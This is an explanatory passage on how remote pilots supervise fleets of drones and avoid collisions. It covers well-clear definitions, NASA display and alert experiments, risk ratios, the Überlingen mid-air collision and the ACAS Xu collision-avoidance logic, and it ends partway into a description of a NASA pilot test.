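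Sakakeeny and colleagues give the example of a remote pilot near Fort Worth supervising four cargo aircraft. The first has just taken off, the second is approaching the busy airspace around Dallas, the third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic at a small airport without a control tower. The pilot has to talk to three controllers and also listen to the shared frequency at the small airport, where other pilots are flying by eye. Each aircraft may use a different type of control link. Even if nothing goes wrong, two controllers could easily call at the same time. By contrast, Wing's pilots had to talk only to answer the researchers' questions during the experiment.

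Supervisors may also find aircraft harder to watch than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched only one vehicle at a time, so the experiment did not test fleet supervision. Using screens alone, they rated their situation awareness at an average of 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and found the drone more demanding. Danger could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight around the car.

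A vest that vibrated to indicate the danger's location raised the average awareness rating for the drone to 21.5, with no significant change in workload. This suggests that vibration could deliver some alerts when a supervisor is busy looking at something else. But people were rating how aware they felt, and a sound had already alerted them that something was about to happen. A supervisor with ten aircraft would also need to know which aircraft the vibration referred to.

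### Ways to make larger fleets manageable

An alert queue collects problems from the whole fleet in one list and puts the most urgent first. This helps with the biggest source of delay that Cummings and Mitchell found, people not noticing problems. Urgency should depend on how long each aircraft can wait, so a drone that has lost its position and is low on battery should come before one that is hovering safely. One pilot who tried Xu's system wanted it to report only problems too complex for the software. This would shorten the list, but the supervisor would depend entirely on the software to identify what it could not handle.

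When one aircraft has a problem that needs long attention, it helps for the supervisor to hand off aircraft to a colleague. It may be better to hand over the healthy aircraft, because they are easier to explain and the supervisor who saw the problem develop can stay with it. A colleague who took over the troubled aircraft would have to understand the emergency from scratch. Either way, the colleague needs spare capacity, and the handover risks the kind of mismatched settings that have caused remotely flown aircraft to crash.

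Pooling lets several supervisors share one fleet. Suppose two supervisors have five aircraft each, and three of the first supervisor's aircraft need 30 seconds of help each at the same time. The third aircraft waits 60 seconds. If the two supervisors share all ten aircraft, it waits only 30 seconds. But if all ten need help at once, the last one waits two minutes under either arrangement. Pooling therefore shortens waits when independent problems happen to fall on one supervisor's aircraft, but not when a storm affects the whole fleet. Supervisors who share a fleet also often help aircraft they have not been watching, and they need a clear rule about who is handling which one.

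A playbook is a set of prepared responses, or plays, each of which the supervisor can start with one command, such as sending every drone in an area to a holding point. This is the best way to handle an emergency that affects many aircraft, because the supervisor's effort doesn't grow with their number. Wing's pause command is a very simple example. A play works only if its designers foresaw the situation, and choosing the wrong one affects the whole fleet at once. A mistaken pause does relatively little harm, since drones already in the air finish their deliveries and return.

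Displays have to change as well. Operators at NASA's Langley centre said they would not be able to monitor several vehicles at once the way they monitored one, according to the trade magazine *Aerospace America*. They would need to leave more of the routine work to automation to have time for emergencies and other unusual events. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes a display that another NASA centre, Ames, built for operators responsible for 100 small drones. It has a map in the middle, a list of the drones and their tasks beside it, and a list of events and alerts. Pilots in Xu's experiment suggested grouping drones by building, so that they could follow a few groups instead of 15 separate aircraft. Grouping makes sense while the drones in a group behave alike, but the display must still highlight any drone that behaves differently.

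### Delivery drones and pilotless air taxis

ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that does research for the FAA, notes that Section 107.35 of the US rules for small drones bars a person from operating more than one at a time. The FAA can waive the ban, and has proposed a new rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The number of drones per person allowed under a waiver depends on what the company has shown about its aircraft and procedures. The 76-drone fleet in the Wing experiment was used for research and was larger than the fleets the pilots handled in their normal work.

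The experiments support approving companies one by one, although this is slow. A single national limit on drones per supervisor would be too strict for drones that never need individual help, or too loose for drones that often do. A regulator could instead ask each company how often a person has to step in, how long that takes, and what happens if the whole fleet needs help while the supervisor is busy.

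The same questions apply to pilotless air taxis, which carry passengers. In China, the aviation regulator approved the design of EHang's two-seat EH216-S in 2023, and in 2025 it allowed two companies to begin commercial passenger flights. The aircraft follows set routes, and staff monitor it from a ground control centre. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is developing a four-seat self-flying air taxi and plans to have each supervisor on the ground oversee several aircraft.

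An air taxi may need help as rarely as a delivery drone, but the help could take much longer. A drone with a fault can land in an empty field, and it has no passengers to talk to. If an air taxi passenger has a heart attack, the supervisor may have to speak to the passengers, choose a landing site near a hospital, and coordinate with controllers and an ambulance. During that time the supervisor can effectively handle only that aircraft, so someone or something else must look after the rest. The number of aircraft one person can safely supervise therefore depends less on the average flight than on how many colleagues are free to take over and how long the other aircraft can manage alone. Short set routes make this easier because the company can prepare landing sites in advance, but a service that flew anywhere in a city would lose much of that advantage.

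### Fighter pilots with uncrewed escorts

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them and carry sensors or weapons. The US Air Force calls these drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and in 2023 it based its planning on two per fighter. In a 2025 demonstration over Nevada, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a cockpit tablet to direct a jet-powered MQ-20 drone.

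The pilot supervises only a few escorts, but must also fly and fight. Fan-out assumes that a person can spend all their time on the fleet. If flying and fighting take up 60 percent of the pilot's time, the 11 aircraft in the earlier example fall to about four, before allowing for any waiting. Waiting would probably also increase. The people in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment supervised four drones from a desk, and their only other task was to answer occasional questions from their commanders, but they still often failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

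Flying the fighter and supervising its escorts would also demand the most attention at the same moments. A missile launched at the formation threatens all the aircraft at once, and the pilot will protect the fighter first. The escorts must be able to survive that period without instructions, so the pilot has to give broad commands in advance, such as an area to search or a distance to keep. In a two-seat fighter, a second crew member could supervise the escorts, but the F-22 and the F-35 have only one seat.

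## Staying well clear of other aircraft

A remote operator cannot look out of the window for other traffic, whether flying one aircraft or supervising ten. Under US law, a pilot who has to give way to another aircraft may not pass "over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The law specifies no distance, so the pilot judges what counts as well clear. Hardy, Jack and Hoffler explain in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* that a detect and avoid system needs a numerical definition instead.

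### From judgement to a formula

RTCA, the US standards body, settled the number with NASA, the Defense Department and the FAA, and published it in 2017 in a standard for large uncrewed aircraft. Two aircraft have lost well clear when all three of these conditions hold at the same moment:

- Modified tau, an estimate of the time left, is between 0 and 35 seconds.
- The predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 feet or less.
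- The vertical separation is 450 feet or less.

If any one of these conditions is not met, the aircraft are still well clear. For example, two aircraft can fly straight at each other and remain well clear if one is 500 feet above the other.

The vertical separation is simply the current difference in height. The horizontal miss distance is a prediction. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and finds the point where the aircraft come closest. If the other aircraft is at position (x, y) relative to one's own and moves at relative velocity (u, v), this happens after a time

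t = −(xu + yv) ÷ (u² + v²)

and the miss distance is √((x + ut)² + (y + vt)²). A negative t means that the aircraft have already passed their closest point, so the software uses zero.

Modified tau comes from TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners:

modified tau = (D² − r²) ÷ (r × ṙ)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft in feet, and ṙ is its rate of change in feet per second, which is negative while the aircraft approach each other. D is a fixed distance, 4,000 feet in this standard.

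Simply dividing the distance by the closing speed makes two aircraft seem safer than they are when they drift together slowly. For aircraft 4,600 feet apart and closing at 20 knots, this gives 136 seconds. Modified tau is only 33 seconds, because it reaches zero when they are 4,000 feet apart, not when they meet. The software treats modified tau as zero at any closer distance.

The protected volume has to be large enough that the uncrewed aircraft normally turns away before an airliner's crew gets a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, but small enough not to disrupt the spacing that controllers use. Its vertical limit of 450 feet is just under the 500 feet that typically separates instrument flights from visual ones.

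### A head-on encounter at 400 knots

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft and another aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, each at 200 knots. They close at 400 knots, or 675 feet per second. Setting modified tau to 35 seconds gives

r² − (35 × 675)r − 4,000² = 0

and the solution is about 24,300 feet. The aircraft therefore lose well clear when they are still 4.0 nautical miles apart.

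If the first alert that requires the pilot to act comes 60 seconds before that, the aircraft are then 10.7 nautical miles apart. Remote pilots in one set of simulations took 17 seconds on average to respond, including the call to the controller. The aircraft close 1.9 nautical miles in that time, so they are 8.8 nautical miles apart when the turn begins. A turn of about 9 degrees is then enough for them to miss each other by 4,000 feet.

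An aircraft that turned by itself could start much later, at roughly 4.7 nautical miles, whereas a pilot with an average response would need the alert at 6.6. The aircraft would need to have turned about 19 degrees by 4.0 nautical miles, which takes around six seconds at the standard rate of 3 degrees per second. The alert comes so early because it must also allow for slower pilots and busy radio frequencies. The sensor has to detect the other aircraft before the alert can sound, so human response time largely determines the range the sensor needs.

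### Smaller volumes for other encounters

A radar with that much range is heavy and uses a lot of power. Many uncrewed aircraft cannot carry one, so standards bodies looked for cases in which a smaller volume would be safe.

| Encounter | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large uncrewed aircraft, original definition | 4,000 feet (predicted) | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
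| Other aircraft broadcasts nothing | 2,200 feet (predicted) | 450 feet | None |
| Small drone in low- or medium-risk airspace | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |

The original volume is large mainly to avoid setting off TCAS, but that reason doesn't apply to aircraft without a working transponder, which cannot trigger a TCAS advisory. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* tested four smaller definitions against the original in two sets of a million simulated encounters. With perfect sensors, the slower drones came dangerously close to other aircraft about equally rarely under all five definitions, and the larger volumes mostly produced more alerts. RTCA's committee chose the definition with no time threshold because it allowed the earliest warning for a given sensor range.

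Hardy and colleagues show that, under the original definition, an uncrewed aircraft meeting a 170-knot intruder head-on has to start turning at least 3.4 nautical miles away. This minimum applies at the most favourable speed, about 59 knots. Slower aircraft take too long to get out of the way, and faster ones close the gap too quickly. Removing the 35-second time limit but keeping the 4,000-foot limit reduces the minimum to 2.4 nautical miles.

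ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) sets the volume for small drones, meaning those up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. It gives two reasons for the smaller volume: these drones close on other aircraft more slowly, and their small size makes a near miss less likely to become a collision.

### What the pilot does at each alert

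The 2017 standard has three alert levels. *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, describes what the pilot hears and does at each.

| Alert | Meaning | Spoken words | Pilot's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive | No loss predicted, but the other aircraft is passing nearby | "Traffic, Monitor" | Watch it and avoid turning or climbing into its path |
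| Corrective (yellow) | Loss of well clear predicted within 55 seconds | "Traffic, Avoid" | Choose a manoeuvre, ask the controller, then fly it |
| Warning (red) | Loss of well clear predicted within 25 seconds | "Traffic, Maneuver Now", twice | Manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards |

The 30 seconds between the corrective and warning alerts are mainly to give the pilot time to radio the controller for approval. Chen and colleagues' simulated pilot, based on averages from experiments, takes 5 seconds to understand a corrective alert and make a plan, 11 to get approval, and 3 to enter the command, for a total of 19 seconds. The response to a warning alert takes 8 seconds because it doesn't include the call.

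The display also helps the pilot choose a heading and altitude. Coloured bands on the compass ring mark headings that would lead to a conflict, and bands on the altitude scale mark altitudes to avoid. If it is too late to stay well clear, green bands show the headings and altitudes that best restore separation.

### NASA's comparison of four displays

An experiment at NASA's Ames centre strongly influenced these bands. In *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016), 16 active-duty US military pilots, who averaged 1,100 hours on uncrewed aircraft, flew a simulated one. Each flew four missions, one with each of four displays, and met six to eight other aircraft per mission. Controllers approved every request to manoeuvre, but the pilots still had to reach them on the radio. The corrective alert appeared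 up to 75 seconds ahead, earlier than in the final standard.

All four displays showed the position and height of other aircraft and gave the same alerts, but they added different guidance. The loss rates below are the share of predicted losses of well clear that happened and for which the researchers held the pilot responsible. The severity score adds up how deeply and for how long aircraft intruded into the protected volume.

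| Display | Added guidance | Loss rate | Total severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information only | None | Just under 20% | 34.4 |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot turns to test a heading, and colour-coded altitudes | About 10% | 30.9 |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands over headings and altitudes to avoid | 6% | 18.8 |
| Omni Bands | Bands that also show how urgent each conflict would be | 4% | 3.7 |

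Pilots who got an alert with no guidance knew they had to do something but not what. Even when they had 70 to 80 seconds, pilots with the plain display lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other displays combined. Some did not turn far enough, and others avoided the aircraft but then turned back towards their route too soon.

Strong evidence shows that bands work better than plain information (p = 0.016 for Stratway+ and 0.001 for Omni Bands). Mueller and colleagues describe the banded displays as significantly better than the vector planner, but their tests support this less well. The advantage came close to the usual threshold for significance with Omni Bands (p = 0.09) but not with Stratway+ (p = 0.56). The difference between the two banded displays could easily be due to chance.

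*SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) gives response times from the same experiment, measured from the alert to the pilot's first command to the aircraft. After a corrective alert, pilots took an average of 24 seconds with the plain display, 27 with the vector planner, and 18 and 23 with the two banded displays. After a warning, they took 8 to 10 seconds with every display. Pilots were slow with the vector planner because they tried one heading after another, which they stopped doing when the warning sounded. Mueller and colleagues describe the vector planner as quicker than the plain display, so it is uncertain which of the two is faster.

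Fern also reports fewer losses, 9 percent with the plain display and between 0 and 4 percent with the others, but the plain display does worst in both accounts. The figures probably differ partly because the two accounts counted losses differently. Mueller and colleagues included cases in which an aircraft clipped the back of the protected volume while moving away, and these were the only losses they attributed to pilots using Omni Bands.

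Guidance helped little when the alert came late. When pilots had less than 20 seconds' notice, 40 of 75 encounters ended in a loss of well clear, usually because the other aircraft had turned unexpectedly. Bands still helped somewhat, because pilots could see a red band growing towards their current heading and were ready to turn before the alert sounded.

Half the pilots flew with realistic sensor errors, which did not increase the rate at which aircraft failed to stay well clear. But an aircraft 500 feet above or below sometimes appeared to be within 450 feet, so alerts switched on and off and some pilots needlessly turned away from traffic that was safely separated.

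The loss rates do not predict what would happen in service, because the researchers scripted the conflicts and the pilots knew that traffic was coming. In real operations, an aircraft would probably encounter another without a transponder less than once every five flight hours. The ranking of the displays is more likely to carry over, and it matches pilots' opinions. *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays* found that pilots clearly preferred the bands.

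### Why the warning needs its own alert

An earlier NASA experiment used a single alert for the whole period from about 70 seconds before a loss of well clear to the loss itself. Fern compared that experiment with the 16-pilot experiment, which had separate corrective and warning alerts.

With the single alert, pilots got the controller's approval before 34 percent of their manoeuvres. With separate alerts, they got it before 65 percent of manoeuvres after a corrective alert and 23 percent after a warning, skipping the call mainly when they were short of time. With the single alert, pilots often skipped the call when they had time to make it, or waited for approval when they did not have time. When 15 seconds or less remained, they waited for approval in 47 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent in the later experiment with separate alerts.

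The displays also changed between the two experiments, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. A third experiment compared the alerts more directly, using aircraft that suddenly turned towards the pilot's own about 10 seconds before a loss of well clear. Pilots responded in 7.0 seconds with the warning alert and 11.6 seconds without it. They had too little time in either case and lost well clear 99 percent of the time, but the intrusions were about three seconds shorter with the warning. NASA changed the simulator during the week of the experiment and did not test the results for statistical significance. The finding still makes sense, because a pilot who hears only "Traffic, Avoid" has to work out how much time is left, and a separate warning removes that task.

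### Too many alerts near an airport

More alerts are useful only if most of them point to a real problem. Fern and colleagues had 18 pilots land a simulated MQ-9 at Santa Rosa airport in California using the rules designed for cruising flight. Light aircraft waiting to land there fly parallel to the runway, and on one side they are only half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) from it. That is closer than 4,000 feet, even though everyone is following normal procedure.

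The system produced alerts for 210 aircraft that the researchers had scripted as threats and 326 that they had not. Only 10 percent of the unscripted encounters led to a loss of well clear. Pilots had to decide which alerts to believe, and they became slow to act. With the full set of alerts, they lost well clear in 34 percent of predicted cases. The figure was only slightly higher, at 39 percent, when the researchers downgraded all corrective and warning alerts to "Traffic, Monitor" and removed the bands.

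Aircraft also turned so often that the average corrective alert ended or changed after only 8 seconds, although the design allows 30. A call to the controller usually takes longer than 8 seconds. The standard had excluded airport traffic for these reasons, and the experiment supports that exclusion. The definition of well clear needs different numbers for places where aircraft routinely fly close together than for cruising aircraft.

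### Radar with a shorter range

The original standard required a radar that could establish a reliable track at 6.7 nautical miles. It assumed an uncrewed aircraft flying at up to 200 knots, and 170 knots is fast for an aircraft without a transponder. By the formula, two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds stop being well clear when they are 3.7 nautical miles apart, about 29 seconds after the radar first tracks the intruder. The pilot would have about 4 seconds to ask the controller before the full 25-second warning period began.

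In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested a lighter radar with a range of 3.5 nautical miles. Twelve military pilots flew a small surveillance aircraft at 60 or 100 knots and met intruders flying at 100 or 170 knots. In the fastest head-on case, the original definition would have left about 10 seconds between detection and loss of well clear, compared with about 40 seconds for the smaller volume of 2,200 feet.

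The pilots stayed well clear in 99 percent of 184 conflicts. Both failures involved the same pilot, who tried to escape by changing altitude alone in an aircraft that could climb or descend at only 500 feet per minute. The study also tested an alternative definition of "well clear", 2,000 feet with a 15-second time limit. It was just as safe, but 54 percent of conflicts reached the warning stage, compared with 26 percent under the 2,200-foot definition.

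Pilots coped with the shorter range partly by responding faster to corrective alerts, in about 12.5 seconds, which was over 5 seconds faster than in earlier work with long-range radar. The shorter range saved weight, but pilots got the controller's approval less often, before 64 percent of manoeuvres under the 2,200-foot definition compared with 86 percent in the earlier work. The pilots considered their performance "as good as it gets", since on a real shift they might be tired or unable to get through on a busy frequency.

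Monk and colleagues cite flight tests in which a combination of radar and cameras on a small aircraft could reliably track other aircraft only within about 1 nautical mile. At a closing speed of 270 knots, that leaves 8.5 seconds before the two aircraft are within 2,200 feet of each other. Even the hurried pilots in this experiment would have reacted too late, so researchers working with such sensors assume that the aircraft will manoeuvre by itself.

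### Bands or a suggested route

Avoidance software can show a pilot bands that mark where not to go, leaving the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot, or it can propose a manoeuvre itself. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) asked nine professional remote pilots to compare the two approaches. The bands came from ACAS Xu, a standard avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and the proposed manoeuvres came from an experimental system that plans a route around the other aircraft and back to the destination.

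The pilots watched videos of two encounters, each with both systems. In the videos, two drones flew at 120 knots on paths that crossed at 90 or 45 degrees, and a simulated pilot responded within a second.

The simulated pilot using the bands turned left to the nearest clear heading. It turned back towards its route as soon as the band receded, which brought the band back. In the 90-degree encounter, it kept swerving like this until it passed 1.0 nautical mile in front of the other aircraft. In the 45-degree encounter, it never got past and ended up flying alongside. With the suggested route, it turned right early and passed 1.3 nautical miles behind.

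Eight of the nine pilots preferred the routes and one had no preference. They rated the route system as more competent and trustworthy, and said that its display gave them a stable picture of how the conflict would end, while the bands kept changing. But when asked to pick out a drawing of the paths they had just seen, the pilots were right about as often with bands (78 percent) as with routes (81 percent).

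The comparison favoured the route system. Many of the pilots' complaints were about turns the simulated pilot had made. They said they would have turned right and passed behind, which the bands allowed. The pilots could not fly the aircraft themselves, and both encounters suited the route system. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR ran the study with Uppsala University and had also developed the route system's software. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might shrink in other encounters or if pilots could manoeuvre for themselves.

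The earlier NASA experiment with the single alert provides better evidence for suggesting a manoeuvre, because its pilots did fly. Two of its four displays proposed one manoeuvre and loaded it into the controls, ready to send. According to Fern's figures, pilots using these displays responded in 10 to 11 seconds and lost well clear in 3 and 7 percent of predicted cases. With the other two displays, they took 14 to 16 seconds and lost well clear in 13 and 14 percent.

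The route system has a practical weakness because it relies on aircraft sharing their intended routes, which a light aircraft that broadcasts nothing cannot do. Bands, by contrast, need only the other aircraft's position and speed.

### Risk ratio

To approve a system, a regulator needs to know how much danger it removes. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of the event with the system ÷ probability of the event without it

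A risk ratio can be calculated for losses of well clear or for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 simulated encounters would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody reacted. If 18 end in one with the system in use, the risk ratio is 18 divided by 100, or 0.18. Those 18 include any that the system caused by turning an aircraft toward danger.

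For small drones, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* sets limits on both ratios. The limits are less strict for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their positions, which are harder to detect.

| Other aircraft | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B | 0.18 or less | 0.40 or less |
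| Has only a transponder, or nothing | 0.30 or less | 0.50 or less |

The limit on loss of well clear ensures that the system deals with a good share of conflicts early, rather than leaving them all to a last-second escape maneuver.

A risk ratio depends heavily on what the simulation includes. Chen and colleagues found that risk ratios for near mid-air collisions rose about fivefold when they replaced all-round vision with a radar that could not detect traffic behind the aircraft. Sensor errors also affect the ratio. For slow uncrewed aircraft with that radar, it was 0.15 with error-free measurements, while a separate study that included errors found 0.22 for a similar group.

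Pilots' behaviour is harder to model than radar. The small-drone limits are based on a pilot who responds as expected, and a separate safety assessment covers failures such as an unresponsive pilot or a broken link. Pilots who do respond may still make different choices, such as turning left, turning right or waiting for the controller. Stroeve and colleagues argue that risk ratios for band displays are quite uncertain because they depend on guesses about what pilots will choose. An aircraft that always flies the suggested route is much easier to simulate accurately.

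### When the aircraft should turn by itself

Automatic manoeuvres are easier to simulate, but that does not necessarily make them better. The swerving pilot in Stroeve and colleagues' videos was software following a simple rule about the nearest clear heading. A person would probably have noticed after the second swerve that the swerves were not working. An automatic system therefore has to plan the whole manoeuvre, including the return to its route.

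A pilot's choice is most valuable when the pilot has time to use knowledge the software lacks. At Santa Rosa, a pilot could recognise that an aircraft flying alongside the runway was about to turn and land behind the pilot's own aircraft. A controller can also tell the pilot that another aircraft is about to descend.

The case for automatic manoeuvring is strongest when a pilot could not act in time because the control link has failed, the sensor's range is too short, or another aircraft turns suddenly at close range. In the last case, even an instant response may not keep the aircraft well clear, but it can still make them pass farther apart.

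The two approaches can also work in sequence. In the 400-knot example, an aircraft could wait about 15 seconds after the warning alert and still have time to turn by itself. Most pilots would have acted by then, since they averaged 8 to 10 seconds in NASA's experiment. The aircraft would sometimes turn unnecessarily. In that experiment, sensor errors made traffic 500 feet above or below look like a threat, and an automatic system with the same errors could turn away from it without the controller's approval.

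## Last-second collision avoidance between automatic systems

When guidance for staying well clear fails, two aircraft may have only half a minute to avoid a collision. They could still collide if both climb or both descend, so on airliners the two TCAS computers coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends.

### How TCAS picks opposite directions

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account of a collision over Überlingen, explains how TCAS times its warnings. TCAS calculates the distance to another aircraft from how long that aircraft's transponder takes to reply, and the reply also contains the aircraft's altitude. Every second, TCAS recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "Traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain and issues a resolution advisory when 35 remain.

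The computer chooses a direction by comparing the two altitudes and avoids making the flight paths cross, so the higher aircraft normally climbs. FAA slides show that the two TCAS units coordinate over a data link between their transponders. If one crew gets "Climb, climb", the other gets "Descend, descend".

The first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot should begin within five seconds. If both pilots do this, the vertical distance between the aircraft grows by 50 feet per second and could reach about 1,400 feet by the time they pass. A stronger advisory, such as "Increase descent", raises the rate to 2,500 feet per minute. Each unit times the stronger advisory independently.

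### Überlingen: the controller and TCAS disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both were the responsibility of a control centre in Zurich, where one controller was working while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The working controller was moving between two screens and two radio frequencies, and a late Airbus was taking up much of his attention.

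Technicians had shut down the main phone lines for maintenance, and the same work had disabled the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know the alert was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
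| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS announces "Climb, climb" | TCAS announces "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |

In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

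Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories could have prevented the collision on their own. BFU concluded that the instruction, though late, would have done so if TCAS had not also sent the 757 down. But the controller's screen did not show TCAS advisories, and he missed the 757 crew's report because the Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same time. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus.

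TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew goes the wrong way. The version on the two aircraft that collided over Überlingen could do so only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction already, and the reversal had to be predicted to produce a larger gap than the original plan. These conditions prevent frequent reversals, which would make crews distrust the system. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart in height eight seconds before impact, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

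A later version, 7.1, improves the reversal logic for such "vertical chase" situations, according to an FAA booklet. The Flight Safety Foundation says the new logic covers both aircraft that manoeuvre against their own advisory, as the Tupolev did, and aircraft without TCAS that happen to move the wrong way.

### Advisories take priority over controllers

Both crews acted broadly in line with their manuals. The 757 operator's manual warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a visual lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument.

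International rules did not settle the matter. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict. ICAO had published a clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it appeared in a volume of mostly technical specifications.

Three months after the collision, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a pilot's commentary on the accident, notes that ICAO now gives advisories priority. BFU also wanted aircraft to transmit their advisories to controllers automatically, so controllers would not have to rely on hearing a radio call.

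The case for giving TCAS priority over controllers is that, in the last half-minute, each aircraft's safe direction depends on what the other is about to do, and only TCAS has coordinated both manoeuvres. This does not assume that TCAS has better judgement than controllers. Looking out of the window is a poor substitute, since the Tupolev's commander reported seeing the other aircraft almost a minute before the collision.

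### ACAS Xu: a problem solved in advance

ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, covers both longer-range guidance and last-resort advisories. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, describe how it produces an advisory:

1. It collects data from ADS-B, transponder replies and an on-board radar, and merges them into one estimate of each nearby aircraft's position and speed.
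2. It looks up the situation in tables that its developers calculated beforehand. These take up 5 gigabytes and give a value for each possible action.
3. It adjusts the values for current conditions. For example, it blocks descents near the ground and penalises changes to an advisory it has already issued.
4. It coordinates with the other aircraft, so that the two receive opposite advisories.

To calculate the tables, the developers assigned penalties to actions and their outcomes. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory has a penalty of 10. If an advisory would leave a 0.1 percent chance of collision, its expected penalty is 20 points: 10 for the advisory and 10 for the remaining risk. If doing nothing would leave a 0.3 percent chance, its expected penalty is 30 points, so the system should issue the advisory. At 0.15 percent, the expected penalty for doing nothing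 falls to 15 points, so the system should not issue it.

The real calculation also has to allow for later decisions, since the system can wait a second and choose again. In terms of costs, it has this form:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the total expected cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and c is the immediate cost. P is the probability that situation *s′* follows, and the last term is the cost of the best action available in *s′*. A computer repeats this calculation for every situation until the numbers stop changing. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, where "partially observable" means that the sensors give only an imperfect estimate of *s*.

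The developers solved the vertical and horizontal problems separately because a combined table would be far too large. Combining two problems with a million situations each could produce a million million situations. ACAS Xu can still issue vertical and horizontal advice together, such as a climb with a left turn. Its first vertical advisories typically specify a climb or descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which suits less powerful aircraft. Its horizontal advisories specify a heading.

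TCAS has never offered horizontal advisories. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues) reports that developers abandoned one attempt to add them because the antennas were not accurate enough.

The longer-range guidance reuses the collision tables to estimate which headings and climb rates would increase the risk, and marks them as bands on the pilot's display. This saves work, but the developers optimised the tables for preventing collisions, not for meeting the numerical definition of well clear. In their tests, about 10 percent of encounters violated that definition.

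### Why only the last-resort advice is coordinated

ACAS Xu does not coordinate its longer-range guidance with other aircraft, probably because the pilot has not yet chosen a manoeuvre. The guidance is given as bands, and the pilot may choose any of several manoeuvres, wait for a controller's approval, or hold course because the other aircraft has to give way. An advisory specifies one manoeuvre, so the other aircraft can plan around it. With a minute or more left, controllers and right-of-way rules can also coordinate the aircraft.

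Uncoordinated guidance could still conflict with an airliner's TCAS. An uncrewed aircraft's bands might leave only a climb open just as TCAS tells the airliner's crew to climb. To avoid such conflicts, *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems* (Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues, 2016) recommends that a detect and avoid system withhold vertical guidance when two conditions are met. Modified tau, the measure of time left horizontally, must be under 50 seconds, and the aircraft must be either less than 800 feet apart in height or less than 50 seconds from reaching the same height.

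They tested the rule and two alternatives on 1.3 million simulated encounters. One alternative applied only when the aircraft were both close to reaching the same height and on course for a small vertical gap. It missed 16.5 percent of TCAS advisories entirely, because aircraft flying level a few hundred feet apart are not closing vertically. The recommended rule missed none, and RTCA's committee accepted it. However, 71 percent of the encounters that met its conditions never led to a TCAS advisory, so pilots would sometimes lose vertical guidance they could have used safely. The 71 percent figure would differ in real traffic, because the simulations deliberately included many rare encounters.

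### How quickly remote pilots responded

NASA tested an early version of ACAS Xu with 16 active-duty military pilots. Each pilot made four flights of about 45 minutes in a simulated MQ-9. On each flight, six other aircraft would have hit the MQ-9 if the pilot had done nothing.

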